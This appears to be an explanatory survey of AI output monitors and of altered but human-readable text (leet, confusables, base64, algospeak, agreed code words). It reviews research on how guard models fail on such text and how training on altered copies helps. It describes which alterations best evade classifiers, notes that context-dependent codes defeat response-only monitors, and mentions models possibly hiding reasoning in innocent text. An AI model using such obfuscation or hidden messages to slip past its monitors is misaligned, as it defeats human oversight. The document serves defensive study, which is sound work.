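# Output Monitors and Altered Text That People Can Still Read

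## What output monitors do and what counts as altered text

An output monitor is software that reads what an AI model writes and can flag, stop or withhold it. Companies that offer large language models run them because the models do not refuse everything their makers want them to. Some users find wordings that get past the refusals, and a harmless request occasionally leads to a harmful answer. Altered text is text whose written form has been changed but that a person can still understand. A person reads "Th3 l1brary" with almost no effort, but a program may process it as an unfamiliar string. Output obfuscation means having a model write its answer in altered form so that a monitor misreads it.

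Several kinds of software do the monitoring. A guard model is trained to label prompts or responses as allowed or disallowed. A constitutional classifier is a guard model whose synthetic training examples come from written rules about permitted and restricted content. An LLM judge is a general language model that assesses text by following instructions, without special training for the task. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal states instead of its text. Most providers also run an input filter, which can block a user's prompt before the model answers. In 2026, OpenAI listed refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection among its defences against cyber abuse.

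### The path of one response

A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many chat products show them to the user as they arrive. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sorts safeguards by when they decide. A prompt classifier decides before generation, so it has to reject every prompt that could produce harm from any model. Many guard models wait for the full response. Streaming monitors score the response as the model writes it. Waiting gives the monitor more evidence, but the user may already have read the harmful part, unless the provider holds back the whole answer and loses the speed of streaming. Deciding early is harder because the same opening words can lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

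*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small streaming guard model. The guard uses the user's prompt as context, because whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for, but it scores only the response. For each new token, it computes the probability that the response up to that point is unsafe. The guard triggers when one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70. Scores of 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.74 and 0.81 would trigger it on the fifth token. A single low cut-off would react to every isolated spike, while a rule that needs a long run of high scores could never catch a harmful answer of two or three tokens. Once the guard has triggered, the verdict stays "unsafe" for the rest of the response.

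The guard only supplies a signal. The application around it can cut the stream, replace the rest with safe text, or let the answer finish and send it to review. When Anthropic's classifiers stop an answer midway, the developer's program receives a response with the stop reason "refusal", often with a policy category and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation, warns that this response counts as a success, so a developer who checks only for errors will miss it. A refusal that the model itself writes, by contrast, arrives as ordinary text.

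Other monitors score a finished text. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's Moderation API, a public classification service that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI does not publish the cut-off it uses to turn scores into flags. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar classifier for logged conversations, which gives 14 scores in one pass and by default flags an item if any score reaches 0.5. An LLM judge normally writes its verdict in words, but an operator can derive a score from the probability the judge assigns to that verdict. Ovalle and colleagues found that for reasoning models these scores cluster near 0 or 1, which leaves the operator little room to adjust the cut-off.

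### Thresholds and error rates

The threshold is the score above which a monitor acts. Some errors remain wherever the operator sets it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the monitor wrongly flags. The calculation includes only safe responses, as *TRACE* (2026) specifies for its own tests, so the rate does not depend on how rare harm is. To measure how often harmful texts get through, researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain disallowed content despite the safeguards.

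Suppose a provider serves one million responses, 5,000 of them to attempts to obtain disallowed content. The model refuses 4,000 of these attempts and answers 1,000, so 1,000 responses are harmful and 999,000, including the refusals, are harmless. Without a monitor, the attack success rate would be 20%. The detection and false-positive rates below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Harmful responses stopped | Harmless responses flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Attack success rate |
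|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% | 6% |
| Middle | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 2% |
| Low | 5% | 980 | 49,950 | 2% | 0.4% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 80 more harmful responses but also flags 39,960 more harmless ones, about 500 for each additional harmful one. Blocking flagged responses would deny tens of thousands of users a legitimate reply, while sending them to human review would require people to read them all.

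Altered text makes this worse because it can lower the score. A harmful answer might score 0.95 in plain spelling and 0.40 in altered spelling. An operator could catch the altered version by setting the threshold at 0.40, but the monitor would then also flag every harmless text that scores 0.40 or more. Such texts are common. Lenin and colleagues report false alarms on "coke" meaning the drink, "shoot" meaning photography, and "kill the lights".

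When an event is rare, even a detector with good nominal performance produces many false alarms. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy, the term *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect in a related task, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector would rank a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only about one alert in 250 would be correct. The share of correct alerts also depended on the harmless cases. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to be difficult.

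Published false-positive rates need careful reading. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitoring systems, and the leading group on model outputs detected 94.3% to 96.1% of harmful responses, with false-positive rates between 0.0% and 6.9%. The test contained 300 harmless exchanges, so a system that wrongly flagged none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1%, which means flagging about 10,000 of every million harmless responses. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations, since rates in production may differ from those on a benchmark.

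A better way to catch more harmful text is to improve how well the scores separate it from harmless text. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of harmless responses, their classifier caught 93.2% of the harmful ones and the next best model caught 65.7%. Another option is to make false alarms less disruptive. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage system at Anthropic in which a light classifier reads all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to a more accurate one. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so that stage can have a low threshold while the decision to refuse stays strict. Their final design, which also uses activation probes, flagged 0.05% of production traffic in tests. The earlier generation had refused 0.38%, and they say this rate and the computing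 it required limited its practical use.

Attack success rates are hard to compare across studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the human or automated judges that decide whether each attempt succeeded are often quite imperfect. The rates also measure different things, because some studies give each request one try while others sample many answers and keep the most successful.

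Altered text is also harder to grade, because a judge must decide whether an answer that nobody can read at a glance counts as a successful attack. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reprints the instructions for the grader of HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests. Under these instructions, an output counts only if it is in English or "otherwise easy for English-speakers to identify". On a strict reading, an answer in a standard encoding would count as a failed attack, although anyone with a decoder could read it.

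An average can also hide one method that works reliably. Providers therefore look separately for universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a domain. OpenAI's account of the biological safeguards for GPT-5.6 says the company is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer, because it hypothesizes that a malicious user would need repeated, tailored help.

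### Word filters, leet and algospeak

People altered text to get past software long before language models existed. Internet forums and chat rooms used word filters, scripts that searched each post for listed strings and blanked them out. Simple filters ignored context, so a ban on one short vulgar word could turn "classical" into "cl***ical", and some filters blocked the name of the English town of Penistone. Users responded by putting symbols between letters, swapping in Cyrillic characters, or inserting a soft hyphen, which marks a possible line break and is normally invisible. Some filters then skipped spaces and punctuation before matching, an early form of normalization, which converts text to a standard form before classification. This caused new mistakes because harmless neighbouring words could run together into a banned one. Leet, the spelling style that writes "elite" as "1337",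 dates from the bulletin board systems of the 1980s. One theory is that its users developed it to get past the operators' text filters. It later became a joke and a way to show membership of a group, and people still use it when the nickname they want is taken.

On social media the same habit produced algospeak, coded words that people use because they believe a moderation algorithm will penalize the plain ones. "Unalive" stands for "kill" or "dead", and "seggs" for "sex". In a 2022 poll, almost one in three Americans on social media said they had used emojis or substitute wording to avoid moderation. Some users had harmful aims, such as the anti-vaccination groups on Facebook that renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party". Many others meant no harm. TikTok users have written in algospeak to support people who self-harm, and others use it to discuss sexual violence or gay and lesbian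 life without losing their audience. A monitor that treated odd spelling as evidence of harm would flag these people first. The codes can also mislead human readers. The actress Julia Fox once left an unsympathetic comment under a TikTok post about "mascara", unaware that the word stood for sexual abuse, and later apologized.

### Three grades of altered text

These practices can be graded by what a reader needs to recover the meaning. The table illustrates each grade with the sentence "The library closes at nine".

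| Grade | What the reader needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Readable at sight | The text alone | "Th3 l1brary cl0ses at n1ne"; "T h e  l i b r a r y  c l o s e s  a t  n i n e"; "The librаry clоses at nine", with a Cyrillic letter in each of two words |
| Readable by a public rule | A decoder, dictionary or translator that anyone can use | "VGhlIGxpYnJhcnkgY2xvc2VzIGF0IG5pbmU="; "La bibliothèque ferme à neuf heures" |
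| Readable only with the conversation | An earlier message that fixed the meaning of the words | "The bakery sleeps at nine", after an agreement that "bakery" means library and "sleeps" means closes |

Text readable at sight includes text with changed spelling, added spacing or confusables, which are different characters that look the same or nearly the same. The Cyrillic letters in the table are confusables. On most screens a person will not notice them, but a computer stores them under different codes from the Latin letters they resemble.

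The first example of a public rule is in base64, a standard encoding that writes any data with 64 printable characters. Few people can read it unaided, but free software can instantly turn it back into English. Text in another language also belongs in this group, although a French speaker would class the French sentence as readable at sight. The grades assume a reader of English with no special training. Experiments can measure how well such readers understand heavily altered text. Widespread code words such as "unalive" also follow a public rule once anyone can look them up.

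A dictionary doesn't help with agreed substitute words. "The bakery sleeps at nine" is a slightly odd sentence about a bakery until the reader sees the message that set up the code. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised outputs, including base64, can be understood without the prompt, while others make no sense apart from it. A monitor that sees only the response therefore lacks the information needed to interpret text in this grade, however capable it is. An exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt that produced it, at least has access to the key. A text that combines several alterations belongs to the most demanding grade among them, since the reader has to undo them all.

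Hidden messages are a different problem from altered text. The sentence "Cats like our sunny east door" spells "closed" with its first letters, but a person who reads it, even with the rest of the conversation, sees a remark about cats and has no reason to look further. Hiding a message this way is called steganography. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses the concern that a model, in the reasoning it writes before answering, might hide its real reasoning within ordinary and seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI reports no evidence of this in Astra. Agreed substitute words can resemble steganography because a single message that uses them may look innocent, but they still count as altered text as long as a person who reads the whole conversation can recover the meaning.

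## How people read altered text

Some altered text stays readable at sight because skilled readers can tolerate misspelled words. Psychologists measured that tolerance long before output monitors existed, mostly to learn how the brain recognizes words. Their experiments show roughly which alterations readers handle easily and which make a text hard to read.

### Letters in the wrong order

In the early 2000s a message spread online claiming that researchers at Cambridge University had found that the order of letters inside a word hardly matters, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. No such study existed. Rayner, White and colleagues tested the idea in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (2006) by tracking the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. They moved letters in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all the words.

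| Letters moved | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "The boy could not solve the problem" | 255 | |
| Inside the word | "The boy cuold not slove the probelm" | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | "The boy coudl not sloev the problme" | 189 | 26% |
| At the start | "The boy oculd not oslve the rpoblem" | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, although half of them said they had not understood a few words. Rayner and colleagues think the true effect on reading is larger than they measured, because they left the short words intact. According to a page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research centre in Cambridge, people often don't notice such misspellings. A human reviewer could therefore read a flagged answer without noticing that someone had altered it.

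In many models of reading, this tolerance arises because the brain records letter order only loosely. In an open-bigram model, for example, the brain codes a word as a set of ordered letter pairs, including pairs that are not next to each other. If the code includes every such pair, "solve" and "slove" share nine of their ten pairs. "Snave", which replaces the same two letters with others, shares only three with "solve".

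Replaced letters slow people down far more than moved ones. Rayner and colleagues recount a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when the replacements were inside the word and looked similar to the original letters ("pncblem" for "problem"), tripled when they were inside the word but looked different ("prkylem"), and quadrupled when they looked different and came at the start ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also suffered, except when the replacements were inside the word and looked similar.

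### Shapes that stand in for letters

Leet also replaces letters, yet people read simple leet easily. In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008) used a method called masked priming to investigate why. A row of hash marks appears on a screen for half a second, followed by an altered word for 50 milliseconds, which is too short for most people to notice it. A normally spelled string then replaces it, and the participant presses a button to say whether the string is a word. If the altered form has already started to activate the right word in the participant's mind, the participant answers sooner.

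None of the participants knew leet. In the second of two experiments, 24 Spanish students recognized words such as MATERIAL in 558 milliseconds on average when they had first glimpsed the same word. When they had glimpsed M4T3R14L instead, they took 563 milliseconds, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. They took 599 milliseconds after M6T2R76L, whose digits do not look like the missing letters. Symbols that resembled letters worked as well as digits. The readers relied on the characters' shapes and did not need to know leet.

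A look-alike letter is a slightly worse substitute than a look-alike digit. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2014), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, found that look-alike digits primed a word as strongly as the word itself did, while look-alike letters did not. A likely reason is that a wrong letter also suggests other words. In *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?*, by Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues (2026), 30 Spanish speakers recognized "neutral" in 593 milliseconds after NEUTRAL, 601 after NEVTRAL and 608 after NEZTRAL.

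Marcet and colleagues also tested whether letters that look alike add to confusion about letter order. In two further experiments, with 51 people each, they swapped either letters that look alike, such as P and R, or letters that do not, such as L and S. A swapped-letter prime helped about equally in both cases. On the word-recognition task, the estimated difference was 0.9 milliseconds, with a 95% credible interval from −5.9 to 7.8. This favours the view that readers identify the letters before they settle the order.

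Foreign accent marks impair reading even less. Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch (2023), in *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, showed 44 Spanish speakers five-letter strings for three quarters of a second and then asked which of two letters each string had contained. About two thirds of the letters in the altered strings carried foreign marks, as in "ãmîgô" for "amigo". For real words, response times were 688 milliseconds with the marks and 690 without, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.7%. Accuracy on invented words fell by about the same amount, so this tolerance seems to arise while the reader is identifying letters and not to depend on knowing the word. Duñabeitia and colleagues advise designers of language filters to build in the same tolerance.

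These differences are a few milliseconds, measured on single words. They explain why lightly disguised text takes almost no extra effort to read, but nobody can use them to calculate how tiring a full page of leet would be.

### What context adds

Loose coding of letter order should cause readers to confuse words like "form" and "from", which differ only in the order of their inner letters. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) counted such words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Of 1,094,782 distinct strings, 1,372 (about one in 800) become identical to another when the order of their inner letters is ignored. Some are very common words, such as "there" and "three".

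Context usually shows which word an ambiguous spelling stands for. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out the ambiguous word in 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, an older language model, choose between the real words it could be. BERT chose correctly 96.58% of the time. However, BERT is only a stand-in for a human reader, and it saw the rest of each sentence in normal spelling. Context helps less when the neighbouring words are damaged too. Rayner and colleagues also point out that readers cannot depend on context alone, because if they did, replaced letters would not be so much harder to read than moved ones.

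### Measuring legibility directly

Developers who test monitors on altered text need to know whether people can read a given altered word. Many researchers had assumed that a word stays readable when one or two characters are changed. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) instead collected human judgements of legibility. They took 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters and replaced a random share of the letters in each with similar-looking characters from more than 100 scripts. They controlled how much each word changed by setting the share of letters replaced and how far down a ranked list of look-alikes the program went to find each replacement.

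The annotators saw two altered versions of a word side by side, without the original. They could prefer one, call both equally legible or say that neither was legible. After each round, the researchers made the two versions' settings more alike to make later comparisons harder. The dataset, LEGIT, holds 30,320 judgements from 150 annotators. Three annotators judged each pair in the test portion. All three agreed on 49.1% of these pairs and two agreed on another 43.6%, and the researchers discarded the rest.

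They then trained a model to predict the judgements. Their best model starts from TrOCR, a program that reads text in images, and takes as input a picture of the altered word next to the original. It gives the altered word a score *s*, where a score above zero means "legible". For two altered versions of a word with scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, training treats σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂) as the probability that people prefer the first, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The same score can therefore separate legible words from illegible ones and rank the legible ones.

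The model achieved an F1 score of 0.91 when classifying words as legible or not. F1 combines the share of its "legible" labels that were correct with the share of legible words it found. On words where all three annotators agreed, F1 was 0.96. The model also picked the version people preferred in 86% of pairs. A simpler predictor that used only the two damage settings classified 68% of words correctly, compared with 87% for the full model. This suggests that the number of changed letters is a poor guide to legibility, and that much depends on which characters replace which letters.

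Seth and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound, since readers can often use context to work out a word that is illegible alone. They studied only one-for-one replacements, so LEGIT doesn't cover added spaces, missing letters or changed order. The annotators reported what they found legible but never wrote down the word they had read, so someone who saw "ban" would call it perfectly legible even if the original was "man". The researchers left out three-letter words to make such mistakes rarer.

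### Choosing items for a test set

A recovery test avoids that weakness because readers have to produce the original. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one for *SinoGlyphBench*, a test of moderation in Chinese. Some of their alterations split a character into its visible parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Others replace the parts with look-alikes from another script, such as the Japanese カロ. Two annotators saw 572 altered forms without context and named the exact original in 99.13% of 1,144 attempts. Wang and colleagues had already looked through the substitutions and removed those they thought unrecoverable. They argue that forms people cannot read are less useful for testing moderation, because there is no stable human reading to compare with the monitor's result.

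Other researchers filter altered sentences by readability rating. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), four annotators scored sentences from 1 (completely unreadable) to 5 (fully readable), and the researchers discarded those below 3. Average scores ranged from 3.5 for split characters to 4.5 for the switch from simplified to traditional characters. Ratings take less work to collect than transcriptions, but they don't show whether the reader recovered the right message.

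Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, measured how readability falls with damage by adding typing errors to 45 English prompts at low, moderate and severe settings. Two raters judged whether each version kept the prompt's meaning and the information needed for the task, and a third settled disagreements. The share that kept both was 88.3% at the low setting, 76.7% at the moderate and 63.3% at the severe. The raters had the clean prompt beside them, which probably made them more generous than a reader who starts from the damaged text.

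This decline limits the problem for a defender. Someone who wants an answer that others can read at sight cannot keep adding changes, because eventually the readers cannot understand it either. A monitor has to handle the alterations below that limit, which are many but far fewer than all possible distortions. The limit is gradual, since most of the severely damaged prompts in Liu's test remained usable. A developer also cannot work out the limit for a mixture of alterations by adding up how much each one impairs reading. *Reading without spaces* (2019) cites two earlier experiments that combined moved letters with missing spaces and reached contradictory results.

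A developer can apply the limit by showing each altered item to people who have not seen the original and having them type what they read. Items that several people read correctly go into the test set. Missing one of the others is weak evidence that a monitor fails in practice. The developer could first sort single words with the LEGIT model, which needs the original words, because the developer has them. The model would be little use in a live monitor, which receives only the altered text.

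Image resolution also affects how well people read text in images. The test images in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) contain two layers of text, one drawn in outlines and one in shading. Ten people with no time limit read 99.7% of the outlined text and 96.3% of the shaded text at 512 by 512 pixels. At 64 by 64, they read none of the outlined text but 98.7% of the shaded text. People can still read some heavily distorted text. In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues cut up and recombined the characters of Chinese idioms and printed the halves of English words on top of each other in two colours. Ten native readers recognized every item.

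### Readers who get past the limit

Most of these results come from people with no special reason to persevere. Someone who badly wants the content will put up with much slower reading. At the normal speed in Rayner's experiment, a 600-word answer takes about two minutes and 20 seconds to read. If replaced letters quadruple the reading time, it takes a little over nine minutes. That would put off a casual reader of a forum post, but it would hardly deter someone who has spent hours trying to get the answer. They can also reread unclear words, look them up or ask for the answer again.

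With software, people can recover text that they cannot read unaided, as long as it was encoded by a public rule. Testing only unaided readers would exclude a paragraph in base64, so a test set needs a separate group of encoded items whose messages an ordinary tool can recover. Spelling correctors and language models make the boundary of readable text even less clear, because they can sometimes repair damaged text that an unaided reader cannot understand.

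How much alteration people can read through also depends on what they know. Perea and colleagues note that leet ranges from simple forms to extremely complex ones, and regular users can read forms that a newcomer can't. Eye-tracking studies summarized in *Nomen est omen* (2009) found that a jumbled word is harder to read the more strongly it is jumbled and the less familiar it is. A gardener may immediately recognize a jumbled "rhododendron" that means nothing to other people. If the likely audience for a harmful answer is specialists, a panel of general readers will underestimate what that audience can read.

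Visual legibility does not affect whether people can understand text that uses agreed substitute words, because every word is spelled correctly. To find out whether people can understand such text, testers have to show them the message that set up the code.

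## How trained classifiers respond to altered text

People read "l1brary" easily because the digit 1 looks like the letter "i". A trained text classifier usually cannot use that resemblance because it works on character codes, in which "i" and "1" are as different as any other two characters. It also depends on the spellings that appeared in its training data.

### From characters to a score

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. BERT, for example, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 whole words and word pieces. Its tokenizer splits each word from left to right, taking the longest matching piece in the vocabulary at each step. The classifier then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The layers of the network combine these vectors into a score.

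An invented classifier that flags messages about libraries shows how a change of spelling affects the score. For simplicity, each token's vector adds one weight to a total. The weights are 4 for "library", 0.6 for "lib", 0.1 for "ry", −0.4 for "bra" and zero for all other tokens. The score is σ(total − 2), where σ is the same function as in the legibility model.

| Spelling | Tokens | Total weight | Score |
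|---|---|---|---|
| library | library | 4 | 0.88 |
| libarry | lib, ar, ry | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| librаry, with a Cyrillic "а" | lib, r, а, ry | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| l1brary | l, 1, bra, ry | −0.3 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would flag only the normal spelling, because it learned in training to give weight to the token "library", while the smaller pieces of the altered spelling mostly occurred in unrelated words. A piece can also raise the score. A filter for sexual content might give "bra" a positive weight, and would then score "l1brary" slightly higher than "library".

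Real classifiers mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours, so a phrase such as "overdue books" elsewhere in the message could keep the score high. This helps less when the altered words are the ones that matter most. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) altered only words from a list associated with toxic comments, by scrambling inner letters, inserting look-alikes or substituting a similarly spelled word. A classifier built on BERT caught 91.4% of toxic Wikipedia comments before the alterations and 60.8% after. It still caught 88.2% when the researchers left the toxic words alone and added repeated harmless phrases. Ten people rated the original and altered versions of 200 comments, and the toxicity ratings for the two versions did not differ significantly.

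Wang and colleagues also found, when testing general language models in SinoGlyphBench, that altering the decisive words did more damage than altering the words around them. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that the average score of a classifier that detects AI-written text fell as look-alikes replaced more of the letters in a text, and then levelled off.

### Tests that expect the same label

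Testing a moderation system normally requires someone to label every test text. Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, avoids most of that work by comparing two outputs of the same system. If *f* is the classifier and *T* is an alteration that preserves the meaning of a text *x*, then *f*(*T*(*x*)) should equal *f*(*x*), and any difference counts as an error.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied this principle to software that moderates user posts. To find out which alterations people really use, three annotators read 2,000 messages from sources that included Twitter and the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They labelled 1,476 as toxic and judged that the writers of 121 of these had deliberately altered the text to get past a filter. The researchers sorted what they found into eleven kinds:

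| Level | Alterations, with harmless examples |
|---|---|
| Character | Look-alikes ("1" for "l"); one character split into several ("VV" for "W"); several merged into one ("m" for "rn"); extra characters ("H*ell*o"); masked characters ("H*llo"); swapped characters ("Waether") |
| Word | Another language ("Hola"); a sound-alike ("Nite"); an abbreviation ("ASAP"); a space inside the word ("Hell o") |
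| Sentence | Harmless sentences around the toxic one |

Sound-alikes were the most common and appeared in over a third of the altered messages, so a test set with only visual tricks would miss many of the alterations people make. An alteration can also create a misleading token, as in the last word-level example, where many tokenizers would turn the greeting into "Hell" and "o".

The researchers then altered toxic texts automatically and submitted them to moderation products from Google, Baidu and Huawei. They tested each product only on texts it had flagged before alteration, and altered only the 20 words most typical of each toxic dataset. The products missed between 0% and 83.9% of the altered texts, depending on the product, the type of content and the alteration. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the low error rates to rules that remove odd symbols before classification. In a separate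 check, two annotators rated 1,100 altered sentences an average of 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity, which supports the assumption that the altered texts should still be labeled toxic.

These results describe older products and posts written by people. The principle also requires a classifier to label harmless text as harmless after it is altered, but every text in the test was toxic, so the error rates don't measure false alarms.

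### Guard models on altered prompts and responses

Most recent tests of guard models alter the user's prompt. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because its Polish test set consists mostly of model responses. The researchers labelled more than 7,000 prompts and responses by hand and set aside 900 for testing, with 50 in each of 14 categories of harm and 200 safe ones. They then made a copy of the test set with 1 to 20 random changes in each text. The changes imitated typing errors, missing Polish accent marks and the mistakes made by programs that read scanned pages.

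Each classifier judged a prompt or an answer without the other half of the exchange. Each score below is the average of the F1 for safe texts and the F1 for unsafe texts. A classifier that labelled everything "unsafe" would score 0.44.

| Classifier | Original texts | Altered texts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the researchers' own data | 0.927 | 0.913 | −0.014 |
| HerBERT, trained on three datasets | 0.935 | 0.879 | −0.056 |
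| PolyGuard-Qwen, as released | 0.924 | 0.882 | −0.042 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 | −0.087 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained further on three datasets | 0.938 | 0.814 | −0.124 |
| WildGuard, as released | 0.766 | 0.675 | −0.091 |

The classifier with the highest score on normal text lost 0.124 on altered text. Larger models were not necessarily more robust either. HerBERT, a Polish relative of BERT, has about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while this version of Llama Guard has 8 billion. Adding the two larger datasets, which consisted of translated examples, helped Llama Guard on altered text but hurt HerBERT. Developers need to measure robustness directly because they cannot infer it from ordinary test scores or the amount of training data.

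The test probably understates the effect of deliberate alteration, because random changes often miss the words that determine the label. The scores also combine missed harm and false alarms, so they do not show which increased.

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 40 safeguards against jailbreaks and sorted them by several features, including whether they act before, during or after generation. They also tested three guard models, first on prompts and then on responses, against nine kinds of attack on a version of Llama 3.

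| Guard model | Attacks passed when it read prompts | Attacks passed when it read responses | Final attack success, prompts | Final attack success, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.5% | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 14.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |

The first two columns count different things, so the much better result for responses does not by itself show that they are easier to judge. A guard that reads prompts is counted as failing whenever it passes a malicious prompt, even if the model then refuses to answer, while a guard that reads responses fails only when it passes a harmful answer. The final attack success rates, which account for the model's own refusals, barely differ between guards that read prompts and guards that read responses.

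The survey also can't show how these guards handle altered answers. Some attacks disguised the request, but the researchers did not systematically alter the answers. A guard that does well on answers in plain English could still fail on the same answers in leet.

### Adding altered copies to the training data

The most direct remedy is to alter the text of some training examples and keep their labels. If the hypothetical library classifier were trained on many messages containing "l1brary", it would learn to give that sequence of tokens a high score. Developers can generate many altered copies automatically, and Anthropic augments the training data of its constitutional classifiers.

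Retraining a classifier on altered text can make it miss far less of it. MTTM trained a BERT classifier for abusive language, generated altered texts that fooled it, and added 300 of them to its training data. Before retraining, the classifier missed between 12.0% and 81.4% of altered texts, depending on the alteration. Afterwards it missed between 0% and 5.9%, while its accuracy on the original test set fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%.

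Kurita and colleagues found a much smaller improvement. Their BERT classifier caught 60.8% of toxic comments containing altered words before training on such words and 69.7% afterward, compared with 91.4% of unaltered toxic comments. Training on a mixture of altered words and added phrases reduced F1 on normal text from 0.685 to 0.653.

The range of words altered probably explains much of this difference. Wang and colleagues altered 20 words per dataset, so 300 examples could cover many of the forms in their test. Kurita and colleagues drew on a list of 50,000 words. They point out that the same swap of two letters can change the tokens of different words in unrelated ways, so learning one altered word may not help a classifier much with another. Defenders also don't know which words a user will alter.

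The effect also depends on the underlying model. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a company report on another Polish classifier, compared three models trained with and without altered copies of the training text, using 520 prompts written to be difficult. With the altered copies, the average F1 across five categories of harm rose by 1.0 point for one model and 5.3 for another, and fell by 1.3 for the third. The finished classifier was trained with altered copies, but six alterations at test time still lowered its F1 from 0.496 to 0.405 and changed 8.7% of its predictions. A program that repaired the spelling before classification recovered most of that loss. Since 97% of the prompts belonged to the crime category, the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

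### Altering harmless examples too

This kind of training particularly risks causing false alarms. If all the altered examples are harmful, a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating odd spelling itself as a sign of harm. It would then catch many altered attacks, but also flag bad typists and people who use algospeak for innocent reasons. All 300 texts that the MTTM researchers added were toxic. Their classifier may have learned to recognize altered toxic words or just to treat any altered word as a sign of toxicity, and their test could not distinguish the two.

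To remove this shortcut, developers can alter harmless examples in the same ways. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard model for Russian and English trained this way. The model has 0.6 billion parameters and answers with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Of its 464,092 training examples, 38,729 are copies altered in one of eight ways, and these include harmful and harmless texts as well as prompts and responses. Where possible, the developers also paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic to keep the topic from becoming a shortcut too.

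The test covered only prompts, using 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian, first in normal form and then with eight alterations. Five of those alterations also appeared in training.

| Requests | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Altered | 12.3% | 13.9% |

Both error rates rose to between two and a half and three times their original level. The developers compared their guard with 14 others on altered requests, and three of the others achieved a higher F1. The best of these, which has 8 billion parameters, missed slightly more harmful requests than theirs but wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless ones.

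The guard missed 8.1% to 13.6% of requests with the five alterations in its training data, and 4.6% to 30.7% with the three that were absent from it. Two of those three had low miss rates, but they only changed the case of the letters, and the training data already contained text with random capitals. Training can therefore carry over to a similar alteration, but a developer cannot count on it. The guard also raised false alarms on a familiar-looking change, flagging 17.3% of harmless requests written entirely in capitals, which people often use without intending to deceive.

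The guard's results on one alteration show how narrow this learning can be. Typing "привет", Russian for "hello", with the keyboard set to English produces "ghbdtn". An early version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form. The developers found that their training and test programs converted a few letters differently, so the test contained substitutions that were absent from the training data. A later version missed 6.1% but wrongly flagged 35.8% of harmless requests in the same form. The developers then changed the balance of altered examples for the released version, which wrongly flagged 26.2% of harmless requests and missed 12.5% of harmful ones. These versions also differed in other ways, so the figures do not isolate the effect of each change.

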